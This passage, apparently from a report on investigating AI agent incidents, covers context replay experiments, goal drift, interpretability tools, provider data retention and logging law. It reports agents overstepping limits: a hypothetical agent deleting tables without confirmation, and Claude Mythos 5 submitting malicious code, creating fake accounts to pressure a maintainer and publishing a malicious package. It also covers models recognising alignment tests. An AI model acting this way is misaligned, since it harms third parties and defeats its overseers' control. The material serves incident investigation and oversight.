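To find out, the investigator restores the context just before the final step, removes or rewrites one item, and samples many continuations. The company must run the agent's tools on a copy of the database. The investigator should decide in advance what counts as the action, which here could be a delete command issued within the next 20 steps without Keller's confirmation.

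The third session began with a memory entry and a compacted summary, and both contained a line about removing the source tables after verification. These counts are invented:

| Context before the final step | Runs that deleted the tables, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| As restored | 72 |
| An unrelated line removed | 71 |
| Deletion line removed from the memory entry | 68 |
| Deletion line removed from the summary | 70 |
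| Deletion line removed from both | 9 |
| Both lines kept, and Keller's condition put back in the summary | 4 |

For two rates p₁ and p₂, each from n runs, a simple 95% range for the difference is

p₁ − p₂ ± 1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

Removing the line from the memory entry lowered the rate by 4 percentage points, but the range runs from a fall of 17 points to a rise of 9, so this is no evidence of an effect. Removing it from both places lowered the rate by 63 points, with a range of 53 to 73. The investigator would need around 630 runs of each version to narrow the range on the small differences to about 5 points either way.

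An investigator who stopped after removing each item on its own would have concluded that neither caused the deletion. Either line was enough to make the agent delete the tables, so it would still have done so with one of them removed. Agents often repeat themselves, and the same instruction may appear in a plan file, a summary, a memory entry and the model's own reasoning, which is easy to overlook. If the investigator restores the context after the model has written "I'll remove the source tables now", removing earlier text will probably change little. The restored step should come before the reasoning in which the model decided to delete the tables.

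Testing every combination of five items takes 3,200 runs, at 100 for each of the 32 combinations. A method that needs fewer runs is to remove all five and, if the rate falls, put them back one at a time to find any that suffice alone. This misses items that work only together, such as a plan whose sixth step is to remove the tables and a note that the first five steps are done. Removing one item at a time from the full set would detect those, so it makes sense to do both.

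The last row of the table matters most for assigning responsibility. With Keller's condition restored, the agent nearly always waited, which suggests the faulty summary caused the deletion. If the agent had still deleted the tables in 70 runs, the company would have had to blame the model. Customers of a hosted model may be unable to restore the condition without changing anything else, because editing the summary can make the provider's server drop the reasoning that followed it.

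### The UK AI Security Institute's replay

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used this kind of replay after one of its own tests went wrong. In July 2026, it asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to find a secret inside a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The institute found no real-world harm. The maintainer had no connection with the exercise, but the model had called its targets "personas".

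In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model attacked because it took the maintainer for part of the simulation. They restored the run to the point just before the model submitted the code. They started each replay from a summary of the transcript, made with the evaluation's usual compaction, rather than from the full context. A simulator without internet access produced the tool results using information from the original transcripts, and each replay had a budget of 50 turns.

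They varied how clearly the summary identified the maintainer as a real person outside the exercise by writing 16 clarifications and inserting from 0 to 16 of them, in steps of two. They ran each of ten models 25 times at each level, for 225 runs per model.

The clarifications changed Mythos 5's answers but not its actions. When the researchers asked it separately about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise, with about four clarifications it answered more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. When it resumed the task instead, it continued the attack in every observed run, including all 25 with all 16 clarifications, though the true rate at that level could be as low as about 87%. After the researchers added a section headed with an instruction not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of about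 4 to 30%.

This is good evidence against the simplest explanation, that the model would have stopped if it had known the maintainer was real. It is weaker evidence about what drove the attack, because the edited summaries still contained the agent's ranked list of next steps, which included the attack, and nobody reported removing that list. This is like restoring Keller's condition in the migration but leaving both deletion lines in place. The researchers also replaced words such as "persona" with neutral ones in every replay, so the experiment can't show how much the original wording contributed.

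Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of the institute's 43 original runs, or 21%. Runs that began from the exercise's opening prompt therefore usually stayed within bounds, whereas those restored from the middle of the worst run did not. This suggests that something the agent had accumulated during that run, such as its plan, was a major cause of the unsanctioned actions in the restored runs. The comparison is rough, because the 9 runs include other kinds of unsanctioned action and the count for the restored runs includes preparations for an attack.

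Whether the attack continued also depended on the model's weights. Claude Opus 5.5 received the same summaries and never continued it. Giving the same context to several models is a way to separate the effect of the text from the effect of training, although Järviniemi and colleagues think Opus 5.5 may have held back partly because it suspected its alignment was being tested.

The researchers also found that reasoning summaries can mislead anyone who doesn't have the full reasoning. Depending on the model, 15 to 45% of the replay transcripts had a reasoning summary that included a refusal to continue. The researchers attribute these refusals to the separate model that writes the summaries. The original incident transcript also contained one, which a reader could easily have mistaken for the agent's decision.

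Few investigators will have this much access. The institute and Anthropic agreed on terms that let a small group at each organization read the unredacted transcripts, and the institute had the full reasoning of every model in the study.

### Goal drift during a long run

In the migration, the rule disappeared from the text. An agent's behavior can also move away from a rule that is still in its context, which researchers call goal drift.

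Anthropic measured this in a different incident involving Mythos 5, a run of 1,881 actions in which the model published a malicious software package on the real internet. The researchers replayed the run from points near its harmful actions, inserting a user message that limited the task to named systems. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the message came last in the context. It stopped in 55% when one turn of its own work followed the message, 45% with two turns, and 40% with three. It never stopped without the message. The researchers saw the same pattern in the two other incidents they studied closely.

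The position of a restored rule therefore affects the result. If the investigator of the migration added Keller's condition at the end of the context, the agent might wait in nearly every run. That result would overstate how well the engineer's original sentence would have worked after hours of copying.

The model's account of its situation also drifted. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to publish the package, the model acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of answers. The figure had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero after the first compaction, then jumped to about 40% after the second. An investigator who restored the same run at two points a few actions apart could get opposite impressions of what the agent believed.

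New evidence does not seem to explain the change. When the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result on its own, the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly read the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. In replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 also answered more often that the maintainer was simulated as the attack went on. Another model judged that the new tool results were evidence against this answer in 18 of 25 runs and supported it in only one.

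In these experiments, the agents lost track of a limit rather than adopting a new goal. Anthropic found no sign that its models were pursuing anything beyond their assigned tasks.

### Resampling reasoning and reading internal activity

An investigator with the full reasoning can apply the same method to a single sentence of it. If the migration agent wrote "Keller hasn't replied, but the row counts match", the investigator could cut the text just before that sentence, have the model write the rest again many times, and compare the results with runs that keep the sentence. The model may well write the same thought in other words, so the investigator has to check each new version for that thought. Customers who have only encrypted reasoning can't do this.

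Reading the model's internal activity requires the weights as well as the tokens. Anthropic used two tools for this. A natural language autoencoder turns the numbers active at one point in the model into a descriptive paragraph, and the template lens scores how closely those numbers resemble the ones that usually come before a given word. In the run that published the package, the two tools gave weak evidence that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. The autoencoder's descriptions can contain false details, and the lens produces only single words, so the researchers took a result seriously only when the two agreed. They still trusted the written reasoning and answers to questions more, mainly because researchers have more experience with them.

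Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes another tool, the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about its own internal activity. One goal is to uncover bad behavior that a model picked up in later training. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) covers an August 2026 study in which these oracles did significantly worse without a safe base model to start from. A provider that might use one in an investigation would therefore have reason to keep earlier versions of its model's weights, though it is unclear whether an oracle trained on an early version can audit a later one.

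Suppose such a tool reported "waiting for confirmation" just before the delete command. As with recovered latent vectors, the investigator would still have to show that the activity behind this report affected what the model did. One way is to change that activity, continue the run and count the deletions again.

### When the restored state does not reveal the objective

An objective that an agent states, or that appears in its context, may have little to do with what it does. In the incident with the published package, Anthropic strengthened the signs that the systems were real just before the model committed to its plan. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the stronger signs. Only a line explicitly stating that the server was live on the public internet stopped it from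 taking its original route, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Asking the agent is no more reliable. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary questions and in 27% of them when the researchers described the answer as a private note.

Removing text can't reveal a tendency in the weights. In the invented counts, 9 of 100 runs still deleted the tables when neither deletion line was present. The cause might be the engineer's request to move the database or a trained habit of tidying up. Swapping in another model would help distinguish the two, but a customer can't investigate the training further, and even a provider may not find the answer there. Anthropic searched its own training records for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and could not identify a single cause.

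Several objectives can also lead to the same action. An agent might delete the tables to finish its list of steps, to save storage or to please the engineer. The restored state fits all three objectives, so the investigator has to create versions of that state in which they lead to different actions. One version could mark the removal step as already complete, and another could add that the old server has unlimited free space. If only the first version stops the deletions, finishing the list is the better explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was probably driven toward completing its task, but they call the question difficult to analyze and their evidence indirect.

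Finally, the model may recognize that it is in a replay. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main comparison for this reason. In a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios, GPT-6 Astra described the tool results as fabricated in its reasoning in 89% of runs. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 9% of the incident replays, so recognition probably doesn't explain its behavior there. However, a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. In the larger set, Mythos 5 raised the idea of an alignment test in 2% of runs, but identified one 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterward what the exercise was for.

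Unlike the institute, the company can restore its old database from a backup and let the agent's commands run on the copy. The row counts would then be genuine, and the agent would have less reason to suspect that someone was watching to see whether it waited for Keller.

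## What agent frameworks and providers retain

Suppose the company hadn't planned for an investigation. It built the migration agent with standard tools, left their settings unchanged, and noticed the missing tables five weeks after the third session. The investigator then has only what the agent framework and the model provider save by default. Some of those records will have expired after 30 days, and the provider may hold others that it doesn't share.

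### Sessions and traces in the OpenAI Agents SDK

An agent framework is a library of ready-made harness code. OpenAI's framework, the Agents SDK, can produce two records of a run. The session holds the conversation history the agent needs to continue, and the trace shows developers what the agent did.

A session exists only if the developer adds one. According to OpenAI's *Sessions*, the SDK then saves the new items from each run, including the user's input, the model's responses and the tool calls, and puts them before the input to the next run. By default, it saves them in a SQLite database. Unless the developer gives the database a file name, it is held in memory and lost when the program ends. If the company had left out the file name, restarting the agent after the third session would have erased the history.

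A program can still change a session after saving it to a file. OpenAI suggests deleting the last question and answer when a user wants to correct the question, after which the session no longer contains everything the model received. The saved items also don't appear to include the agent's standing instructions, which OpenAI's sample code sets separately when it creates the agent. An investigator would therefore need both the session file and the version of the code that ran.

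Tracing is on by default, and the SDK sends traces to OpenAI's dashboard. OpenAI's *Tracing* describes a similar feature in the company's hosted service for agents. Each model response gets a span with its input, output and model name. Each tool call gets a span with its arguments and result, where available. In OpenAI's sample trace, one turn lasted 97 seconds, involved three agents, 11 model responses and 10 tool calls, and used 252,468 tokens.

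OpenAI describes the recorded input as items such as a user message or a tool result, so it is unclear whether each span contains the full request or only the new items. The token counts provide a rough check. In the sample, the main agent used 126,390 input tokens to produce six responses, an average of about 21,000 per response. If the recorded inputs contained far fewer tokens, the trace would be missing most of the context.

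For a tool connected through MCP, the dashboard shows the tool's response in a panel named "Call", while the panel named "Result" can be empty. An investigator who opened only the "Result" panel might conclude that the row count had returned nothing.

Customers can download traces from the hosted service only if their organization has export enabled, and a download doesn't set up delivery of later traces. OpenAI's guide gives no deletion date for traces. In the forum thread *Urgent Need for Ability to DELETE Agent SDK Traces from Org Data*, a user reports finding no way to remove a trace that had captured sensitive data by mistake. The traces may therefore still exist after five weeks, but the company can't be sure.

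Data can still be kept after tracing is turned off. In another thread, *Sensitive data in logs*, a developer disabled tracing and told the SDK not to log model and tool data. The traces stopped, but the developer's information kept appearing in the dashboard's logs. The most likely explanation is that those settings control traces and the program's own log files, while the dashboard was showing responses that OpenAI stores by default. An investigator who finds no trace may still find stored responses.

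Other tools keep records on the company's own machines. LangGraph, another popular framework, can save checkpoints of an agent's state during a run, while Claude Code and Codex write session files to the user's disk. The company can read these without a provider's permission, but it should copy them before a cleanup setting or a reinstallation deletes them. A checkpoint holds the variables the developer chose to track, which may not include the request the harness built from them.

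### OpenTelemetry's conventions

Companies that use several frameworks often want all their traces in one format, and usually choose OpenTelemetry. Its conventions for generative AI give standard names to details such as the model, token count and operation type. These conventions are unfinished, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has the status "Development". The software vendor TrueFoundry reported in August 2026 that this was still the case.

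The conventions make recording message content optional and leave it off by default, which protects personal data and saves storage space. A span for the call that produced the delete command might therefore show that the call used 40,000 input tokens and took six seconds, but not whether those tokens included the engineer's condition.

Software that uses OpenTelemetry doesn't always follow this default. *OpenTelemetry OpenAI Agents instrumentation*, an add-on for OpenAI's framework, logs prompts and completions unless the developer turns this off. An update can also change what a tool records. Version 0.4.0 of Google's Agent Development Kit for the Go programming language recorded the full model request and response in its spans. Version 0.5.0 recorded only details such as the model name and token counts, and had no setting to record the full messages.

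An investigator therefore can't tell from a company's use of OpenTelemetry whether the text survives. The company can check in advance by sending its agent a distinctive sentence and searching the stored traces for it, and it should repeat this test after every update.

Even a trace with full content was probably designed for debugging and monitoring. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and compares ways of logging on ten criteria. Five concern what a log contains: the state of the agents and their workflow, inputs and results, measurements such as time and cost, any reasoning the model exposes, and permissions. None of the five covers the exact weights, the seed or the state of the serving software. The survey concludes that detailed logs don't necessarily provide sufficient evidence.

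### What OpenAI stores

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of customers' calls on its servers to enforce its usage policies. It also keeps application state from those calls to support its features, such as letting a developer continue a stored conversation. Customers can access some logs meant for their own use, such as the traces in the dashboard.

| Record | What it can contain | How long OpenAI keeps it by default | Who can use it |
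|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse-monitoring log | Prompts, responses and the results of safety classifiers | Up to 30 days for most services | OpenAI |
| Stored response (Responses interface) | The response data | At least 30 days | Customer |
| Stored conversation | Messages, tool calls and tool outputs | Until the customer deletes it | Customer |
| Hosted agent | The agent's application state | Until the customer deletes it | Customer |
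| Prompt cache | Encrypted keys and values from the KV cache | Up to 24 hours | OpenAI's serving software |
| Compliance log (ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu) | Events in the organization's ChatGPT workspace | 30 days | Customer's administrators |

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for at most 30 days and stored responses for at least 30, so after five weeks the investigator can't count on either. A company that had used stored conversations or OpenAI's hosted agents would be in a better position, because OpenAI keeps those until the customer deletes them. A company that had used the older Chat Completions interface would have no stored responses, since by default that interface keeps no application state apart from a few temporary items.

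OpenAI may keep the abuse-monitoring logs for longer than 30 days if the law requires it, or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or another party from harm. When a customer runs a response in the background, OpenAI writes it to disk for about ten minutes so that the customer's software can collect it. OpenAI then deletes the response under one of its restricted arrangements, unless the customer explicitly requested storage.

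The prompt cache is the only item in the table that contains the model's internal state. OpenAI may keep this state on its GPU machines for up to a day, but it doesn't offer it to customers as a record. An investigator without access to it would have to recompute it.

OpenAI's compliance logs are append-only, which makes them good evidence, but OpenAI deletes them after 30 days. Customers who want to keep them longer have to download them continuously. The logs cover an organization's use of ChatGPT, so they wouldn't help with an agent the organization built on OpenAI's API.

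### The limits of zero data retention

OpenAI customers can apply for zero data retention, under which OpenAI leaves their content out of its abuse-monitoring logs and doesn't store their responses, even if they request storage. A weaker option, modified abuse monitoring, also keeps content out of those logs but lets customers keep using the storage features.

Even with zero retention, OpenAI may store the data it needs to provide stored conversations, hosted agents and searchable document collections. If an agent sends data to another company's MCP server, that company's policy applies. OpenAI also keeps any image that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, so that staff can review and report it.

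Anthropic has similar exceptions to zero retention. It keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them, regardless of the retention agreement. If a developer requires the model to answer in a fixed format, Anthropic may cache some data for up to 24 hours. Zero retention doesn't cover its beta products or several of its subscription plans unless the contract includes them.

OpenAI's tracing is on by default for other customers but unavailable to organizations with zero data retention. These organizations tend to have the most sensitive data, so they would most need to explain an agent's mistake. They have to build their own log, and if it fails, the provider has no copy.

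Google has separate terms for its consumer apps, developer interface and cloud service. A company whose agent used Gemini would have to check the terms for the service it used, and ask separately about abuse logs, stored data and logs that customers can access.

### The 2026 dispute over retention

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the requirement applied on every platform that offered the models. It affected only organizations that had zero retention, because Anthropic already kept other users' data. Those organizations could keep using older Claude models on their existing terms, but to use the new ones they had to turn on retention in a workspace or, on Microsoft's cloud, create a separate subscription.

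By default, no Anthropic staff could read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated system had flagged it, and a log that the reviewers couldn't alter recorded each access. The policy describes no way for a customer to get a copy, so the 30 days of data would have been of little direct use to the migration's investigator.

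Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". In the same report, Anthropic acknowledged a real risk to its business, especially if competitors did not follow.

OpenAI, by contrast, announced on August 19 in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it would keep zero retention and add a system called Private Safety Processing. Under zero retention, the content stays in storage the customer controls, and software looks for patterns across related interactions. OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of a problem. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the content, for instance to appeal a decision.

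By then Anthropic was under commercial pressure. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* called the June policy a "big unforced error" and quoted Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, who expected Anthropic to change course once it saw the effect on revenue.

Anthropic changed course on September 1 with *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which introduced a system designed with more than 100 customers, including several of the largest US banks. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyzes a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and sends any alerts to the customer's own staff for review. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with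 zero retention.

The system entered public beta on November 23, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*. When it detects a risk, it creates a "Safety Case". The customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. The Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. The beta works on Anthropic's own platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and support for Microsoft's cloud is due to follow.

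As of late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still sets a 30-day minimum for data retention by default for versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, therefore overstates the change. Eligible customers can use the new system, or temporarily use the three Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic can withdraw the temporary option.

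OpenAI has also qualified its commitment to zero retention. Its current documentation includes zero retention with Private Safety Processing, but says OpenAI may make particular models ineligible for zero retention for particular customers after notifying them in writing. In one version of this, OpenAI keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs on its own servers and does not let people review it unless the law requires it. In another, which OpenAI can use to investigate or prevent severe risks, its staff may read content that its classifiers flag.

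The two companies have therefore ended up with similar systems. Both want automated monitoring across many requests, and both let some customers hold the data but can insist on holding it themselves in some cases.

The move to customer-held data may matter more to an investigator than the dispute that led to it, because monitoring data stored in the company's own cloud account would provide a record of prompts and outputs that doesn't depend on the company's harness. The investigator could search that record for Keller's name, or compare it with the harness's log to find omissions. It's unclear from the public descriptions how long the rolling window is, or whether the stored data includes the text that Anthropic's server adds to a prompt or the model's full reasoning in readable form. The Stack reports that customers will store the data under their own retention policies, so a company might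 be able to keep it longer than the monitoring needs.

### Arguments for deletion and retention

An agent's log can be more sensitive than a chat history because it includes whatever the agent read. The migration agent worked on a customer database, so its tool outputs could contain names, addresses and payment details of people who had never dealt with an AI company. A provider that stores this data for many customers is an attractive target for thieves, and deleting the data prevents its later theft from the provider.

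Some organizations also can't easily let a provider's staff read their data. Anthropic's customers told it that strict rules govern who may see material such as privileged legal documents and reports on drug safety. Adding another company that stores sensitive data can mean notifying every client and rewriting contracts. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers personal data and allows companies to store it when they have a legal basis, so CX Today's claim that storing the data violated the regulation is too broad. But a company would still have to justify 30 days of storage, and some evidently decided they couldn't.

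The safety argument is that some attacks can't be detected from any single request. An attacker can send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another. Either conversation on its own could come from an ordinary security worker.

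This argument is stronger for agents because they can spread one task over many calls and sessions. Pogorelec describes an operation, from Anthropic's September threat report, that targeted about 50 organizations. An AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. OpenAI adds the case of an agent that continues after someone has told it to stop, which is close to what happened to Summer Yue's inbox. Software that checked each deletion separately could not detect the earlier instruction unless the request still contained it.

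This is a strong case for keeping data for some time, but a weaker one for having the provider keep it. OpenAI and Anthropic now accept that automated monitoring can work on data in a customer's storage. The main drawback of customer storage is that the customer becomes responsible for evidence that may count against it. If the migration agent had damaged another company's database, the agent's owner would hold the prompts and outputs and might have a reason to delete them. The owner would find it harder to destroy a provider's copy, though the provider might also want some evidence to disappear. An outside party could keep hashes of the records to detect later changes.

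Thirty days of traffic is enough for monitoring software to connect related requests, but it can be too little for an investigation. The company in this example discovered its loss after five weeks. It should keep its own log for at least as long as it might take to notice a problem. It could reduce the privacy risk by restricting access and by deleting logs of routine runs sooner than logs of runs with destructive commands.

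### Retention by court order

A court can override both a provider's deletion policy and a customer's wish to delete. In 2025, the court hearing The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep user content that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as developers without a zero-retention agreement, and that it included chats users had already deleted. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were exempt. Data under zero retention was also exempt, because OpenAI had never stored it.

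OpenAI called the demand an overreach that conflicted with its privacy commitments. The newspaper and the other plaintiffs wanted the outputs because they might support their case. OpenAI said its normal policy would have deleted the data within 30 days. Its obligation to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025. That October, it was still storing some user data from April to September 2025, with access limited to a small legal and security team.

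The order supports one argument for zero retention, since a provider can't preserve or hand over content it never stored. It also shows that a provider may hold a record for months while the deployer can't use it. If the migration had run on OpenAI's interface in June 2025, the prompt for the delete command might have been among the preserved data. The deployer still couldn't have retrieved it by asking, because OpenAI said it could use the data only to meet legal obligations.

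### Comparison of the main systems

The table compares what the main systems save under ordinary settings. "Default" means the customer gets the record without changing a setting. "Optional" means the customer has to turn something on or save the record. "Provider only" means the customer cannot access any copy that exists. "Not established" marks points that are unclear. The Agents SDK column covers traces and session files, and the Claude Code column covers the data it can export to a monitoring system.

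| Record | OpenAI Agents SDK | Claude Code | OpenAI's servers | Anthropic's servers | Google's servers (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Absent | Absent | Provider only | Provider only | Provider only |
| Seeds | Not established | Absent | Not established | Not established | Optional for a seed the customer sets |
| Assembled request | Default in traces, but completeness not established | Optional | Provider only, with prompts in logs for up to 30 days | Provider only for covered models, or optional in customer storage | Not established |
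| Tool outputs | Default in traces, optional in a session file | Optional, cut at 60 KB by default | Default in hosted agents' traces, optional in stored conversations | Same as the assembled request | Not established |
| Retrieved documents | Default in traces if a tool returned them | Optional, as part of the request | Source files until deleted, but inserted text not established | Uploaded files until deleted, but inserted text same as the request | Not established |
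| Memory writes | Default in traces if a tool made them | Not established | Not established | Default in the hosted memory store, otherwise not established | Not established |
| Reasoning | Not established | Not established | Full text provider only, encrypted copy optional | Full text provider only, encrypted copy returned by default | Not established |
| Server state, including the KV cache | Absent | Absent | Provider only, up to 24 hours for the prompt cache | Not established | Not established |

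## What laws, standards and proposals would require to be logged

A company that relies on default settings can lose much of its evidence within weeks. The European Union's AI Act will require some companies to keep logs for at least six months, but that duty hasn't taken effect, and most of those companies will largely decide what to log. Researchers have proposed more specific records, though they disagree about whether a log of the agent's actions is enough.

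### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging duties cover only high-risk systems. These include systems used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, and safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that moves a company's database would probably fall outside both groups, even if it did serious damage. But an agent that ranks the company's job applicants would fall under hiring. If a recruiter told that agent to ignore gaps in employment and compaction dropped the instruction, the agent could mark applicants down for gaps.

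The AI Act's *Article 12* would require the ranking agent to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help identify risks or substantial changes to the system, or help the provider and deployer monitor it. Article 19 requires the provider to keep these logs for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*), and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer (appliedAI Institute, *Record Keeping*).

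In the Act, the provider is the business that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the business that uses it. A company that built the ranking agent for its own use would be both, while the developer of the underlying model would normally be neither. The duty covers only logs under the company's control, which include the requests its harness sends but not the text that the model's developer adds on its own servers or the readable version of the hidden reasoning.

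Keeping logs for six months would have been enough for the database migration, where the company noticed the missing tables after five weeks, but might not be enough for an applicant who complained after eight months. The Act requires a retention period that suits the system's purpose, so a hiring system may need more than the minimum. Other laws, especially on data protection, can shorten the period.

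The logs are mainly for the companies and the authorities. According to datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, the provider must explain to deployers how to collect, store and interpret the logs, and must give authorities access on request. A body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality agency, can request information through the market surveillance authority.

Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Those systems must log when each use began and ended, the database they searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. An investigator could use this record to repeat a search that produced a match, if someone had kept the database and the model. The list omits inputs that produced no match, so the investigator might be unable to examine a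 case where the system missed someone.

For every other high-risk system, Article 12 describes the purpose of the log but not its fields, and it doesn't mention prompts, tokens, model versions or seeds. The company could log each ranking, its time and any human override, and argue that it had complied. That record would not support playback, which needs every model response and tool result. On a stricter reading, the log should also cover compaction, because losing an instruction creates a risk. That reading seems closer to the article's purpose, but the wording doesn't settle the question.

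These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026 for systems such as the ranking agent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and on August 2, 2028 for those connected with regulated products.

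A system already in service when its date arrives comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterward. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change. Companies often switch an agent to a newer model while keeping the same harness. Whether that counts as a significant design change could determine whether a private company has to keep these logs.

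### Draft standards for AI logging

Technical standards could settle some of what the Act leaves open. If the EU adopts a standard for the Act, authorities presume that a company following it meets the requirements the standard covers. Two logging standards are in preparation. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and the European one, prEN 18229-1, had reached public comment.

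The European standard refers to the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, for much of the technical detail. An earlier draft of 24970 (ISO/IEC, 2025) makes risk the basis for choosing what to log. A company decides which events to detect and which of those to record, and justifies its criteria in the system's documentation. The draft allows logs to include inputs, outputs, decisions and snapshots of the system, with "model state" among the examples, but doesn't require them in every case. One company might save the full context of every call and another only selected events, and both could conform if their risk assessments supported their choices.

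VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from a German engineering association, lists what the draft requires logs to record. Much of it concerns errors, including error codes, their severity, and any retries, fallbacks or escalation that followed. The draft also requires context such as timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. These fields suit software that fails visibly, but the migration agent's delete command succeeded, so it would have produced no error code, and the ranking agent would have returned its list as usual.

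Other parts of the draft would help more. User requests and their outcomes can trigger logging, so the log might include the engineer's original message about Marta Keller. Companies would also have to make links between events traceable where this is feasible and necessary to manage risk. An investigator could then trace the engineer's condition to the summary that omitted it.

The draft's introduction says that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". This is a good reason to log broadly at first and delete unnecessary records later, since a company can't go back and log what it missed. But according to VDE, companies should keep logs long term only if a legal or regulatory purpose requires it, and outsiders need permission to see them.

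### Government and financial records

Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, a US federal agency does not create a federal record merely by using an AI platform. A prompt or output probably becomes one if the agency saves it in its own systems and uses it for official business. Material that stays on a service such as ChatGPT or Claude doesn't necessarily count, so an agency might have no duty to obtain the hidden reasoning behind a decision.

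The guidance lists five common uses of AI, including researching a question, drafting a document and summarizing a meeting. In all five, a person asks for text and receives it. These uses describe agents less well, because much of an agent's important text passes between steps without anyone reading it. The guidance lets agencies destroy some "intermediary" records once the next version exists. If an agency treated compacted summaries that way, it could delete the summary that left out Keller's name as soon as the agent wrote a later one.

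Under the guidance, however, models and code written by or for an agency are likely to be federal records. An agency that commissioned its own model might therefore have to keep the weights until its records schedule allowed their disposal, but an agency that used an unmodified commercial model would not.

Financial firms have had recordkeeping duties for much longer. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers, which trade securities for clients or themselves, to keep business communications for at least three years and many transaction records for six. A firm that keeps these records electronically must either use storage that prevents changes or keep an audit trail from which it can restore altered or deleted records. If a firm's AI agent emailed a client and placed an order, an examiner could read the email and trace the order years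 later. The rule doesn't mention a model's context or reasoning, and whether an internal prompt counts as a business communication is debatable.

Under the EU AI Act, financial institutions that provide high-risk AI systems must keep those systems' logs as part of the documentation that EU financial law already requires.

| Instrument | Who keeps the record | What it has to contain | Minimum period | Who can use it | Reconstruction it ensures |
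|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, most high-risk systems | Provider and deployer | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | Six months | Both companies and the authorities | A timeline of selected events |
| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Provider and deployer | Also times of use, database, matching inputs and verifiers | Six months | Both companies and the authorities | Repeating a successful search, if the database and model survive |
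| ISO/IEC 24970 (2025 draft) | Companies that adopt it | Events chosen by risk, with details of errors | Depends on other law and company policy | People with permission | A timeline of failures and responses |
| Federal Records Act guidance | US federal agencies | AI material saved and used for official business | Depends on the records schedule | The agency and those who scrutinize it | The text that officials relied on |
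| SEC Rule 17a-4 | US broker-dealers | Business communications and transaction records | Three or six years for most records | The firm and its regulators | What the firm sent, received and traded |

None of these minimums guarantees that an agent's run can be played back, and none requires logging the exact tokens needed for recomputation. A company could comply with all the rules that apply to it and still be unable to tell whether its agent had a particular instruction in context.

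### Proposals for investigating incidents

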